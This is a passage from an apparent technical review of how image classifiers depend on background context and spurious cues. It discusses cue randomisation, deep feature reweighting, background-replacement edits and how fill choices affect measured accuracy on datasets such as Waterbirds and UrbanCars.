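| Right | Wrong | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Without the second object's influence, the classifier gets the images in the second row wrong. The background's weight is still 3, and the second object no longer helps outweigh it. But the lowest lead has risen from −1.5 to −0.5. In this model, removing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in particular groups.

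Alavi tested this on Waterbirds images with an added watermark as a second cue. Training with random backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both cues during training raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. On UrbanCars, randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%.

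These results depend on knowing which cues to change. In an experiment with eight artificial cues, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other cues were misleading. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that a network may pass a test for known cues because it has switched to an unknown one, so passing does not prove that it recognises the object.

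### The costs of removing context

Retraining can lower accuracy in familiar scenes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that deep feature reweighting lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. On new photographs with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, the retrained network would make about three times as many errors.

The potential loss of accuracy was much larger in Alavi's experiment with cats and dogs. An ordinarily trained network was 99.2% accurate when the four artificial cues were as reliable as in training, but the animals alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73%. Some useful context also can't be replaced by information from the object. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* gives the example of a matchstick hidden by the glare of its flame, which is not part of the matchstick but may be the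 only visible evidence of it. The method can allow for such cases by adding no noise to any part of the image.

Methods that mark or replace the background also need accurate masks or edits. Roder and Schweighofer tested background replacement on computer-generated vehicles and attributed most of the remaining gap in accuracy to errors in separating the vehicle from its surroundings. Alavi found that automatically generated edits raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars to 72.0%, compared with 94.1% for exact edits. Across the datasets tested, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background.

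Edits that damage the object can be worse than edits that change too little. In the watermark experiment, Alavi replaced the bird with a bird of the other class in 5% of the edited images but kept the original label. For a network trained with random backgrounds but unchanged watermarks, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The wrong labels made the bird a less reliable cue, while the watermark still predicted the label even in the mislabeled images.

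In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) find the regions that most affect a prediction and train the network to classify images without them, which requires no object masks. They fill the removed regions with a mix of blur, average colour and coarse image detail to avoid unnatural blanks. For one CLIP model, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ImageNet and by 18.0 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions. But these gains do not show that the network relies less on context, because a removed region could just as easily be a swan's head as the water around it.

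A network can adapt to the fill without learning to ignore real surroundings. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network only on birds against grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on grey but 75.2% in real scenes, where the network trained on balanced natural backgrounds reached 91.9%. The grey images contained no background cue to learn, but they also didn't train the network to recognise birds among trees or waves.

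A network may do better on a test that uses the same fill as its training because it has become familiar with that fill. In Dembinsky and colleagues' study, sufficiency training showed the network objects against the dataset's average colour, and the test of reliance on the object used that colour too. Part of the rise in accuracy on objects alone may therefore reflect familiarity with the fill. The gains on images with random backgrounds do not have this problem. Context scores measured with a grey fill could likewise fall after training on grey surrounds, even if changing the background from forest to water still altered the features. Measuring the response to several real backgrounds that were not used in training would show whether the network relies less on its surroundings or has only become familiar with the fill.
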